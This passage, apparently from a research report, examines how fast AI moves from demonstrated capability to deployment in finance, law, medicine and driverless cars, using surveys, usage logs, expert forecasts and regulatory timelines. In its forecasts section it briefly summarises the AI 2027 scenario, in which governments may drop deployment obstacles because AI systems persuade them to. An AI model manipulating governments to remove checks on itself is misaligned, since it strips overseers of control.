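A June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, found that 62% of financial firms had agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That report might count an agent that can act only within fixed rules as autonomous, but the UK supervisors put such agents in a separate category. The difference between the two results may therefore be due more to definitions than to what firms are doing.

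Use in consequential work is harder to track. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that firms rated 62% of their AI uses as having low materiality, meaning little importance to the business, and 16% as having high materiality. It also classed 2% of uses as fully autonomous. The 2% figure for 2026 is a share of firms rather than uses, so the match doesn't show that autonomy has stayed the same.

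The 2026 survey shows that outside suppliers have become much more important. They provided 39% of all AI systems but 53% of the highly material ones. An outside system was about 1.8 times as likely as an in-house one to be highly material, up from about 1.1 times in 2024. Only 24% of firms say they understand these systems in depth, according to 凤凰网, and 81% rely mainly on the supplier's assurances. A bank may get its most important models sooner by buying them than by building them, but its staff are less able to validate them.

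Finance outside the UK also uses AI mostly for internal work. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that four of the industry's five most common uses were back-office functions.

### Liability, checking and permission compared

| Use | Who bears the loss from an error | Who can check the output | Permission in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's brief | The client, and the lawyer through fines or lawsuits | The lawyer, the opponent and the judge | Not needed |
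| Legal service without a lawyer | The client | Often nobody until the case goes wrong | Usually needed |
| Automated trading | The trading firm, then other investors | Other programs | Not needed from a regulator for each program in 2010 |
| Credit decision | The lender, or an applicant wrongly refused | The lender, mainly after repayment or default | Bank's internal approval |
| Diagnostic software | The patient, and sometimes the doctor, hospital or maker | A clinician, sometimes only much later | Often needed from a regulator |
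| Choosing military targets | People at or near the target | Military staff, if they have time | The military's own approval |

The need for permission seems to explain much of why some professions started using AI later than others. Lawyers were filing text from ChatGPT three months after its release, while device makers first had to take their products through regulatory review. Permission explains less about when people stop checking AI's output, since lawyers didn't need permission to start using AI but are still responsible for every page they file.

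Autonomy came earliest where a firm could measure its own errors and pay for most of them. A trading firm knows within seconds or days whether a program is losing money, and a lender finds out within months or years, but a client may never discover that a lawyer missed a better argument. This may partly explain why even the approved AI law firm started with debts of at most £10,000, where the facts are often simple.

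Large banks are an exception to this pattern. They can measure trading losses very well but still keep language models away from trading decisions. A language model's errors may be less predictable than a conventional program's, and a single error could cost far more than the model saves. Trading firms also have working automated systems, so a new one has to outperform both those and human traders. A self-represented litigant who can't afford a lawyer has no such alternative and will accept a much less reliable tool.

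## Surveys and usage logs across occupations

Surveys and usage logs can show how many people in a profession use a tool, while court rulings and bank announcements can at best date its first use. Surveys and logs also cover many occupations with one method, so they allow a fairer comparison of medicine, law and finance than records that differ from field to field. Their main weakness is that they seldom distinguish a doctor who asks a chatbot to reword an email from one who asks it what to prescribe.

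### Feasible tasks and observed tasks

In March 2026, Anthropic compared the tasks that language models could speed up with the tasks people were already giving to Claude. It took the tasks from O*NET, a US government database covering about 800 occupations, and their ratings from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. A task was rated 1 if a language model alone could at least double its speed, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's theoretical exposure is the average rating of its tasks.

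Anthropic then looked for the same tasks in its logs. A feasible task is covered if it appears often enough in work-related use. A covered task counts fully if Claude does it with little human input and counts half if a person works through it with Claude. The occupation's observed exposure is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

In an invented example, paralegals spend 20% of their time on a task that Claude does alone, 30% on one they do with Claude's help, and 50% on tasks that don't appear in the logs. Their observed exposure is 20% + 0.5 × 30% = 35%. If they used Claude for every task but always stayed involved, their exposure would be only 50%. Some of the shortfall in careful professions therefore comes from the measure counting assisted work at half weight.

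Yanatma (2026), in *How AI will reshape work*, gives these figures from Anthropic's data:

| Occupations | Theoretical exposure | Observed exposure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 94.3% | 35.8% | 58.5 points |
| Business and finance | 94.3% | 28.4% | 65.9 points |
| Legal | 89% | 20.4% | 68.6 points |
| Healthcare practitioners | 59.9% | not given | unknown |

Anthropic's own text gives an observed figure of 33% for computing. Law has slightly lower theoretical exposure than finance and a larger gap between that exposure and observed use, which fits the idea that personal liability slows lawyers down. But architecture and engineering have a theoretical exposure of about 85%, and observed use is only a twentieth of that, so liability can't be the only explanation unless it deters engineers far more than lawyers. Claude may be less popular with engineers, or less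 useful with their software.

In health care, medical record specialists, whose work is mostly clerical, have an observed exposure of 66.7%. But Anthropic had not observed Claude authorizing drug refills, even though that task has the highest feasibility rating. Anthropic suggests that legal constraints, software requirements and human checking could slow the adoption of AI for such tasks, and that the model's limitations could explain why other tasks don't appear in the logs.

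These differences are in percentage points and have no start or end date, so they are not deployment gaps. Theoretical exposure comes from judgments about speed, not from tests of whether a model does the task reliably, so it is not a demonstrated capability either. The judgments date from early 2023, so they probably understate what current models can do.

Still, the ratings are informative about where use has appeared. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.64 between theoretical and observed exposure across 756 occupations, so the ratings account for about two-fifths (0.64² ≈ 0.41) of the variation in observed exposure. The rest must come from other factors, such as regulation, access, errors in the ratings or the ways Claude's customers are unusual.

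### What one company's logs leave out

The most obvious problem is that a task can be missing from Claude's logs either because nobody uses AI for it or because people use another company's product. Drug refills are an example, since Utah had announced its pilot of Doctronic's prescription software two months before Anthropic's paper. The logs also include only the business traffic that goes directly through Anthropic, so they miss organizations that reach Claude through another cloud supplier. They don't cover the Pentagon's classified networks either.

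Anthropic can't reliably tell who is asking. A question that matches a nurse's task might come from a nurse, a student or a worried parent. Anthropic tries to separate work from personal use, but how well this works depends on what people reveal in the conversation.

The measure can also overstate use. A task counts as covered once it appears often enough, even if most people in the occupation still do it without AI, so the 20.4% for law doesn't mean that lawyers do a fifth of their work with Claude. SaaStr reports that the share of occupations with at least a quarter of their tasks in the logs rose from 36% in January 2025 to 49% by November. This is good evidence that people were trying Claude on a wider range of tasks, but not that they had handed over more of the work.

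In its June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) linked the logs of about 9,700 users to their survey answers. These users said AI could do a larger share of their work than the observed exposure of their occupations would suggest. This could mean that the logs miss a lot, that keen users overrate AI, or that they do only the parts of the job that suit it. About 30% of the respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women. Respondents with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their work that AI could do about ten points lower than those in their first year did. If senior people make more of the consequential decisions, this is a reason to expect slower uptake in those decisions.

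### What businesses and employees report

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the largest regular survey of AI use by US businesses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million employers outside farming. About 117,000 responded to extra questions on AI between November 2025 and February 2026, a response rate of roughly 10%. The large sample keeps random error small, but the results would still be biased if businesses that ignore the survey use AI more or less than those that answer.

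The main question covers the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". According to the Federal Reserve (2026), it now asks about "any of its business functions". The new wording nearly doubled reported use, so part of the increase in reported adoption between 2024 and 2026 comes from the change in the question.

Under the new wording, the share of businesses using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In the spring, the share was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, according to Your AI Reference (2026). By December 2026, the overall share had reached 25%, and 28.2% of businesses planned to use AI within six months,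 according to a Goldman Sachs tracker cited in CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026).

The survey gives a two-person bakery the same weight as a national bank. It found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to 32%. This difference in weighting explains much of the disagreement between surveys of firms and surveys of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms using AI in late 2025 with the roughly 41% of individuals using generative AI for work.

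Gallup uses web surveys of a randomly recruited panel to ask employees how often they use AI in their jobs. It sampled 23,068 people in August 2025 (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*) and 23,717 in February 2026 (Kemp, 2026, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the newest results.

| Use of AI at work | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
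|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 45% | 50% | 53% |
| At least a few times a week | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| Daily | 10% | 13% | 16% |

Half of US employees had reached the lowest level of AI use by February 2026, three years and three months after ChatGPT's release. Regular use is much less common but growing proportionally faster. Daily users made up 22% of all users in August 2025 and 30% a year later, so people are returning to AI after trying it.

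Daily use of AI was 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, which include law firms. It was 17% or lower in the other seven industries. Even where employers had introduced AI, only 14% of employees strongly agreed in May that it had transformed how work gets done. Factories were similarly slow to reorganize work after adopting electricity.

### Many users, few hours

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI and that more than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but only for 1.5 hours a week on average.

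If 100 such executives each work 40 hours a week, they work 4,000 hours in total. If 70 of them use AI for 1.5 hours each, they use it for 105 hours, or 2.6% of the group's working time. If the 1.5 hours is instead an average across all 100, including those who never use AI, the total is 150 hours, or 3.75%. In either case, 70% of the executives use AI, but at least 96% of the group's working hours don't involve it. GenAI.mil's user and prompt counts show the same pattern on a larger scale.

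Hours of use are a poor measure of stakes, though. A doctor who spends two minutes of an eight-hour day asking a chatbot about the most difficult patient uses AI for 0.4% of the day. If the answer changes the treatment, those two minutes could matter more than an hour of writing letters with AI. A survey would have to ask about the decision to detect this.

### Physicians and lawyers

Doctors are much more likely to use AI than the average employee. The American Medical Association's 2026 survey found that 81% of physicians use it, according to *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026). The association's earlier surveys found 38% in 2023 and 66% in 2024.

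The 2024 survey of nearly 1,200 physicians shows how much these totals depend on what counts as use. It counted doctors as users if they used AI for at least one listed task, ranging from translation to help with a diagnosis. The most common use was writing billing codes, charts or visit notes, at 21%. Two-thirds of doctors counted as users, but only about 12% used AI for help with a diagnosis, which is close to the consequential decision. That share had barely changed in a year, while the share using AI for any purpose had grown by 28 percentage points.

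The 12% is too old to apply to 2026, because chatbots that answer clinical questions have spread quickly since it was measured. But the 81% doesn't measure how many doctors now let AI influence a diagnosis. Medicare claims don't show this either, because nobody bills separately for a drafted note or a question typed into a phone.

The American Bar Association's technology survey of private practice found that AI use among lawyers rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. Use was much higher in large firms than among lawyers who practice alone, as in the Census data. The 30% covers any AI-based tool, so it includes lawyers who use AI to search for cases but read every case themselves. It also predates most of the court rulings on invented citations and is too old to be a good estimate for late 2026. Gallup's figure for daily use in professional services is newer, but it combines lawyers with accountants,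 consultants and many others.

The surveys of doctors and lawyers can't show that medicine adopted AI faster than law, because the medical association gave doctors a long list of uses that might have reminded them of software they would otherwise have forgotten. The UK's financial supervisors asked more useful questions, which separated firms that use AI at all from the very few whose AI agents act with little human involvement.

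### Uses that hospitals still refuse

Some of the remaining delay is deliberate. *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, October 2026) describes which AI uses technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and other US health systems continue to rule out, and why. Surveys suggest that health system leaders' acceptance of AI depends mainly on whether a human checks its work. These leaders accept AI that advises a clinician much more readily than AI that acts alone.

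Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* reports one such survey, in which 62.5% of leaders named misinterpretation of data as the top risk of AI working without human oversight. Three-quarters relied on people to validate AI output, and half said AI should support human decisions instead of replacing clinical tasks. Only 12.5% said fully autonomous AI had been the most valuable kind for them. These figures are all exact eighths, which suggests the sample was small, so they are better evidence of what leaders worry about than of how common those worries are.

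The worry is reasonable because a model that misreads one laboratory value can produce a fluent but wrong recommendation, and a clinician who knows the patient may be the only one who notices. Clinicians and patients seem to agree with the leaders. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells clinical reference software, found that neither group wants AI to replace human decision-making.

Yet Pennic (2026) reports in *CCM and KLAS Research Report* that 93% of health systems deploy AI, though fewer than half have a dedicated data environment for testing it. The sample was just over two dozen leaders, according to UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026), so the 93% means all but about two of them. Qventus (2026), which sells AI software to hospitals, surveyed more than 60 technology leaders and found that only 4%, or two or three health systems, had scaled AI up with measurable outcomes. The deployment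 gap for hospitals can thus look almost closed or almost entirely open, depending on whether deployment means any use or large-scale use with measurable outcomes.

### Use that nobody approved

Official records start when an institution adopts a tool, but its staff may already have been using one for months. Suppose a chatbot comes out in January, a doctor starts asking it about patients in February, and the hospital approves it two years later. Based on the hospital's records, the gap between release and use would be just over two years, even though the doctor started using it after one month.

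The Census survey can be used to estimate indirectly how often workers use AI without their firm adopting it. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, but workers used it in their tasks in 23% of firms. Workers therefore used AI without adoption by the firm in at least 5% of firms, which is more than a fifth of the firms where workers used it. Weighted by employment, the minimum is 9% (41% minus 32%). The true figures must be higher, because some firms adopt AI for a business function without any workers using it in their tasks.

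Not all of this use is forbidden. The owner of a small firm may know that an employee writes letters with a chatbot but not think of it as the firm using AI. One person also answers the survey for the whole business and may not know about use that employees hide. The survey therefore probably misses the use that matters most for safety, such as a clinician pasting a patient's history into a personal account against the hospital's rules. Nobody at the hospital has tested the chatbot for that purpose, and if the advice is bad, the medical record may not show where it came from.

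Most of the tasks in the Census data are mundane. Among firms whose workers use generative AI, 85% use it for writing or editing, 50% for finding information or technical help, and 47% for analyzing documents. But these categories could easily include high-stakes work, since contracts, discharge letters and court filings are all documents. Unapproved use has probably made the gap between demonstrated capability and first use very short in every profession where people work at a computer, but how far it has spread in high-stakes work is unknown.

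### Do stated obstacles predict adoption?

Hospital leaders blame their suppliers more than their regulators for holding back AI. In Qventus' *Beyond the Pilot* (2026), 74% named dependence on their medical record software supplier as a top barrier, and a quarter had no clear process for measuring how well AI performs. In Hughes's *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage* (November 2026), Google Cloud's Aashima Gupta warned that unpredictable costs and growing technical complexity could keep hospitals from moving beyond pilots. Qventus and Google both sell products meant to help with these problems, so they have a reason to emphasize them.

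A supportive manager is the clearest correlate of regular AI use among employees. Gallup found that employees who strongly agree that their manager supports AI use are 1.7 times as likely to use it at least a few times a week. Part of this correlation may arise because managers have more reason to encourage AI in jobs where it already works well. The Kenyan clinics are better evidence that support matters, because the tool's effect there grew after the clinics began coaching their staff.

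To test whether a stated obstacle delays adoption, researchers would need to ask organizations what is stopping them and check later which ones had adopted AI anyway. The nearest available test concerns expectations and motives. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compares the AI use that businesses told the Census Bureau they expected within six months with the use that businesses reported six months later. The predictions were within two percentage points on average, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. That is a large error for early 2025, when only about 9% of businesses planned to use AI.

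The direction of the errors changed over time. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Adoption then exceeded expectations for a while, and by late 2025 the two nearly matched. Firms in finance and professional services still underestimated the growth in their own AI use. People in these fields complain about model reviews and professional liability, but if such obstacles were holding back AI use in general, we would expect these firms to have overestimated that growth. The obstacles may still hold back high-stakes uses, but a question about AI use in "any" business function doesn't distinguish those uses from others.

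Businesses' motives for using AI predicted outcomes less well than their expectations did. Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons businesses gave for using AI in 2016–2018 with what later happened in their industries. Industries where firms had wanted to automate labor showed no statistically significant fall in labor's contribution to output growth. The industry data are coarse, so some firms may well have achieved their aims. But if businesses' reasons for adopting AI don't clearly predict the results, we should be similarly cautious about their reasons for not adopting it.

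### Where the gap is closing

Surveys show the gap closing for access and occasional use, and more slowly for regular use. They show very little about when people stop checking AI output. Among US businesses that use AI, 66% say it only helps people with their tasks, but that figure comes from a single period, so it can't show whether the share is changing.

Anthropic's logs offer a better view of autonomy, though mostly for low-stakes work. A typical blog post written with Claude in an ordinary chat took 13 rounds, while one written in Claude Code, its programming tool, took a single request. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decides for itself, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 higher on average. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more within the same kind of task, and some of the difference remained when both products ran on the same model. A product's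 design may therefore lead people to stop checking even when the model hasn't improved. In the chat data, users stayed more involved in work that matched better-paid occupations, taking about one and a half times as many turns per conversation as in work that matched the worst-paid third. That is mildly reassuring about consequential work, but the logs end with Claude's answer, so they don't record whether a lawyer read the cases before filing the brief or a doctor checked the dose.

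## Expert estimates and forecasts of the delay

In the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimate the deployment gap in two fields. They write that AI coding assistants came into widespread use among software developers within one to four years of release. Healthcare AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years to reach widespread deployment, because of regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which gives the estimates a lot of authority, but neither seems to be based on a measured delay.

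### Where the Safety Report's figures come from

*A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants* (Liang, Yang and Myers, 2023), the source cited for coding assistants, asked 410 developers in January 2023 how they used tools that suggest code as a programmer types, such as GitHub Copilot, and why they gave up on some of the suggestions. Copilot's users said they wrote a median of 30.5% of their code with its help. That figure measures how much they used Copilot at one moment, and it includes no start or end date for calculating a delay. The survey also can't show how widespread the tools were, because it recruited people who had already shown an interest in the online projects for Copilot and a rival called Tabnine. About 4% of those emailed replied. Copilot had been available for only about 19 months, counting a limited preview, so nobody could yet have observed a four-year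 delay for it.

For health care, the Safety Report cites a 2022 Brookings article by the economists Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis, *Why Is AI Adoption in Health Care Lagging?* The article makes an argument about causes, such as regulation and access to data, but does not measure how long products took to go from a successful test to routine use. It also came out before ChatGPT. Both ranges are therefore best read as the judgment of the report's writers.

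The judgment may be reasonable, but the healthcare range of three to five years fits the cases with known dates poorly. It is too short for IDx-DR, the eye-disease system, which was still far from majority use nearly six years after its trial ended. But it is too long for OpenEvidence's reference chatbot, which the company said more than 40% of US physicians were using daily less than three years after a language model passed a medical exam.

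Subtracting one range from the other also doesn't show how much slower medicine is than programming, because the two ranges have different starting points. The range for coding assistants counts from a product's release, while the range for diagnostic systems counts from a research result, which may come years before there is a product.

### Rival forecasts

Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether deployment gaps will narrow quickly or persist. Some expect faster deployment once organizations see productivity gains and competitive advantages. As evidence of rapid uptake, the report cites the 2024 study of US adults' use of generative AI, whose significance Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. Others think that organizations and regulators need years to adapt whatever the technology can do. Here the report cites Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which is mostly an argument from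 history. (Both men also contributed to the Safety Report.)

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades assumes that safety concerns and the slow pace of organizational change will keep limiting AI's spread in consequential tasks. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a much faster spread that mostly bypasses ordinary institutions. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its best models for its own research. In early 2027 the models become better than any human programmer, and they speed up the design of their successors enough to produce systems far beyond human ability within about a year. Other organizations adopt AI widely only after that. In one of the scenario's two endings, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028 where AI systems can build a robot economy without the usual red tape.

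That path depends on two assumptions. The first is that internal use speeds up AI research enormously, even though some experiments take a long time and new chip factories take years to build. The second is that governments remove the obstacles to deployment, either because they are racing each other or because the AI systems persuade them to. If only the first holds, AI becomes extremely capable but the deployment gap is very long.

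Hospitals' slow adoption of AI in 2026 is weak evidence against *AI 2027*, because the scenario doesn't depend on hospitals adopting AI quickly before AI research speeds up. Evidence about AI companies' own research would be a better test. The hard test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view would come after such a speedup, and would be whether courts and hospitals had also started to adopt AI faster.

One survey suggests that much of the wider disagreement is about capability. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with staff at Anthropic, which published the study. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI would be capable of at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link between the two beliefs was very similar.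 The groups therefore seem to disagree much more about what AI will be able to do than about what would follow. But unemployment is only one consequence, and both groups could be underestimating the delay before it.

### What an expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of 339 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff, policy specialists and other experts separate questions about AI capability and AI use. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports the panel's forecasts from the second half of 2025.

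| Question | Type | Median expert | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | Use | 18% | 7% to 35% |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | Use | 20% | 7% to 46% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | Use | 25% | 8% to 54% |
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, 2030 | Capability | 75% | A quarter of experts said 60% or less, and 23% said at least 90% |
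| Chance that AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | Capability | 60% | A quarter of experts said under 30%, and a quarter said over 81% |

For the questions about use, the spread is the middle half of a distribution that combines every expert's range of uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues attributed 53% of the variation in the work-hours forecasts to experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and 47% to disagreement between experts. Economists and computer scientists gave similar answers. The median member of the public expected only 10% of work hours to involve AI.

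The Safety Report's statement that experts expect driverless vehicles to remain limited in 2030 comes from the ride-hailing question. "Limited" fairly describes the median but not the upper quarter of the combined distribution, in which driverless cars provide nearly half of all trips or more.

None of these questions directly measures high-stakes use with no person checking. The drug question comes closest to forecasting the gap, because it counts only approved drugs that were discovered with AI methods available after 2022. The combined median rises from 2.5% of sales in 2027 to 6% in 2030 and 23% in 2040, as one would expect if discovery speeds up but clinical trials still take years.

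The panel's experts also estimated what share of panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid", meaning among other things that AI outcompetes any human software engineer. The average estimate was 23%, which is a forecast of panelists' future opinions rather than a 23% probability of rapid progress.

### Able to do a job, allowed to do it

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's April and May 2026 forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a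 system exists. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

A system could meet this definition while no court allowed it to represent a client and no insurer paid for its diagnoses. A forecast of what developers can build doesn't cover what legislators, regulators, insurers and voters will permit. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurance programs, pay for the reading of a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The government would have to change that rule, however good the software became.

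In an invented example, there is an 80% chance that AI can read scans as well as a specialist by 2035. If it can, there is a 50% chance that the law lets it work alone by then, and if the law does, a 50% chance that insurers pay for it and hospitals buy it. The chance that it works alone in hospitals by 2035 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20%. A forecaster who correctly gave the capability an 80% chance would be far too confident if they gave deployment the same chance.

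Institutions don't always wait for the capability, although the multiplication assumes they do. People were asking ChatGPT about their symptoms before any language model had passed a medical exam.

### Radiologists after ten years

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to The New Republic, he said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten. Gans, who was there, remembers no pushback from the other researchers on stage, and distinguishes Hinton's prediction about the technology from his advice about training.

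The prediction was partly right. On some kinds of image, AI caught up with individual radiologists within the ten years. Google's mammography system found more cancers in past NHS scans than the first human reader did, and in the Swedish trial AI allowed one radiologist to do most of the work of two. But Hinton didn't limit his remark to particular kinds of image. Eight years after Hinton's remark, a physician wrote in The New Republic that deep learning still couldn't do what a radiologist does. Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz said in Knowable Magazine that even a system that is more reliable on average will make some mistakes a person wouldn't, so radiologists end up evaluating its decisions.

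The advice was much worse than the prediction. There is still a shortage of radiologists, even though the number active in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made imaging faster and cheaper. Radiologists also consult with other doctors and carry out procedures, which image-reading software doesn't do.

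Hinton therefore overestimated how broad the capability would be and, more seriously, ignored the gap between AI having the capability and hospitals being able to do without the doctor. His advice required an especially long forecast. Residency often takes five or six years, so a doctor who began in 2016 would have qualified around the end of Hinton's five years and then worked for decades. In 2025 Hinton clarified that he had meant only image analysis, and said that radiologists would work with AI.

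The growing number of radiologists doesn't show that they avoid AI. A hospital could use AI on every scan and still have to hire more radiologists if doctors order enough scans.

### Driverless cars

The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that early forecasts put mass adoption of driverless cars in the 2020s. In September 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million driverless taxis on the road the following year.

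When those deadlines passed, Google's sister company Waymo was running a small driverless service near Phoenix, and Tesla's software still needed a driver's supervision. Both men had misjudged capability. No company had a car that could handle most American ride-hailing trips by itself, so faster permits would not have made either forecast come true.

The technology has since improved a great deal. By early 2026 Waymo was reporting more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. Lyft provided about 16 million rides a week in 2024, so Waymo would have had to grow twentyfold to provide half as many. Waymo has been expanding quickly, but in late 2026 driverless service is still limited to selected cities, five years after it was forecast to be the normal way to take a Lyft.

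More of the remaining delay now comes from the deployment gap. The World Economic Forum considers robotaxis technologically feasible but says the costs of software development, infrastructure and expansion are still slowing their rollout. It expects large numbers of them in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, mostly in China and the United States, with Europe staying cautious until at least 2030. Robotaxis already work elsewhere, so a lack of working cars can't explain Europe's caution, but driving well in Phoenix doesn't prove that a car can handle snow or medieval streets.

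Regulators can also withdraw permission. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next year, and a forecast extrapolated from miles driven would have missed both events.

Later forecasts have slipped by less. McKinsey's *Where to next?* found that experts' expected dates had moved back by one to two years on average since its 2023 survey. Experts now expect robotaxis to roll out globally at large scale in 2030 instead of 2029, and fully autonomous trucking to become viable in 2032 instead of 2031.

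### Forecasts that were too slow

By contrast, recent forecasts of AI capability have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders expected slightly too much, and what they forecast within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd had also published forecasts and counts them among the underestimates.

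The expert panel's answers show the same tendency. In spring 2026, the panel's median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed three weeks later, the evaluation group METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

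Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. That was ten months after Murphy and colleagues published the panel's forecasts for 2040. The solution doesn't refute the panel's forecast of a 60% chance, but the quarter of experts who put the chance below 30% now look much too cautious.

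Forecasters who expect a capability to arrive later than it does can underestimate the gap between capability and use. For example, a forecaster might expect a capability in 2035 and its wide use in 2040. If the capability arrives in 2027 and wide use still comes in 2040, the gap is 13 years instead of five.

Forecasts can also predict AI use later than it happens. US firms in finance and professional services have underestimated the growth of their own AI use. In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon begins contracting directly with the fictional company OpenBrain only in late 2026, and bureaucracy slows the integration. In fact, OpenAI won a Pentagon contract in June 2025, and according to press reports, US forces were using Claude in the air campaign against Iran by the end of February 2026.

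## Whether testing and regulation fit inside the gap

If hospitals take five years to adopt a new kind of AI, regulators might seem to have five years to test it and write rules for it. But a delay like this helps safety only if four conditions hold:

1. Its length is predictable.
2. It lasts longer than testing and rule-making take.
3. Someone uses it for testing and rule-making.
4. Serious harm waits for deployment.

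Products that need a regulator's permission come closest to meeting all four. General-purpose models do much worse, because people can use a new model within days of its release and its developer can use it even earlier.

### How predictable the window is

People have been bad at predicting how long deployment will take. A co-founder of Lyft expected driverless cars to provide most of its rides by 2021, and they still don't. But lawyers were filing text written by ChatGPT in court before OpenAI had announced that any of its models could pass the bar exam. A regulator who planned around a typical gap would have acted far too early on driverless cars and too late on court filings.

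The minimum delay is more predictable when a use of AI requires permission. For example, the FDA normally reviews a new autonomous diagnostic device before most patients encounter it. There is no such minimum delay for a chatbot that a doctor opens on a phone.

Governments can also shorten the minimum gap. The FDA now lets a few companies offer devices before it authorizes them, and a Pentagon board can waive testing requirements that aren't in a statute. Anyone who expects at least a year to prepare is relying mostly on governments keeping the rules that require permission before use.

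### How long rules take

The European Union's AI Act is an ambitious attempt to have rules ready in advance. It regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Many of its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for credit assessment, law enforcement, employment and education, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is also high-risk.

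The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment moved that date to 2 December 2027, and Leaseurope, a trade association, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI inside products. The duties for stand-alone systems will start six years and seven months after the proposal and five years after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

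The amendment postponing the deadline took effect on 27 July 2026, only six days before the original date, according to the law firm Cooley. ComplexDiscovery dates the final approval by the Council, which represents the member governments, to 29 June, but the European Parliament's timeline gives 29 May.

US states have moved faster. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives the signing dates of the California and New York laws, and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the dates they take effect. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

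| Rules | Enacted | Duties start | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
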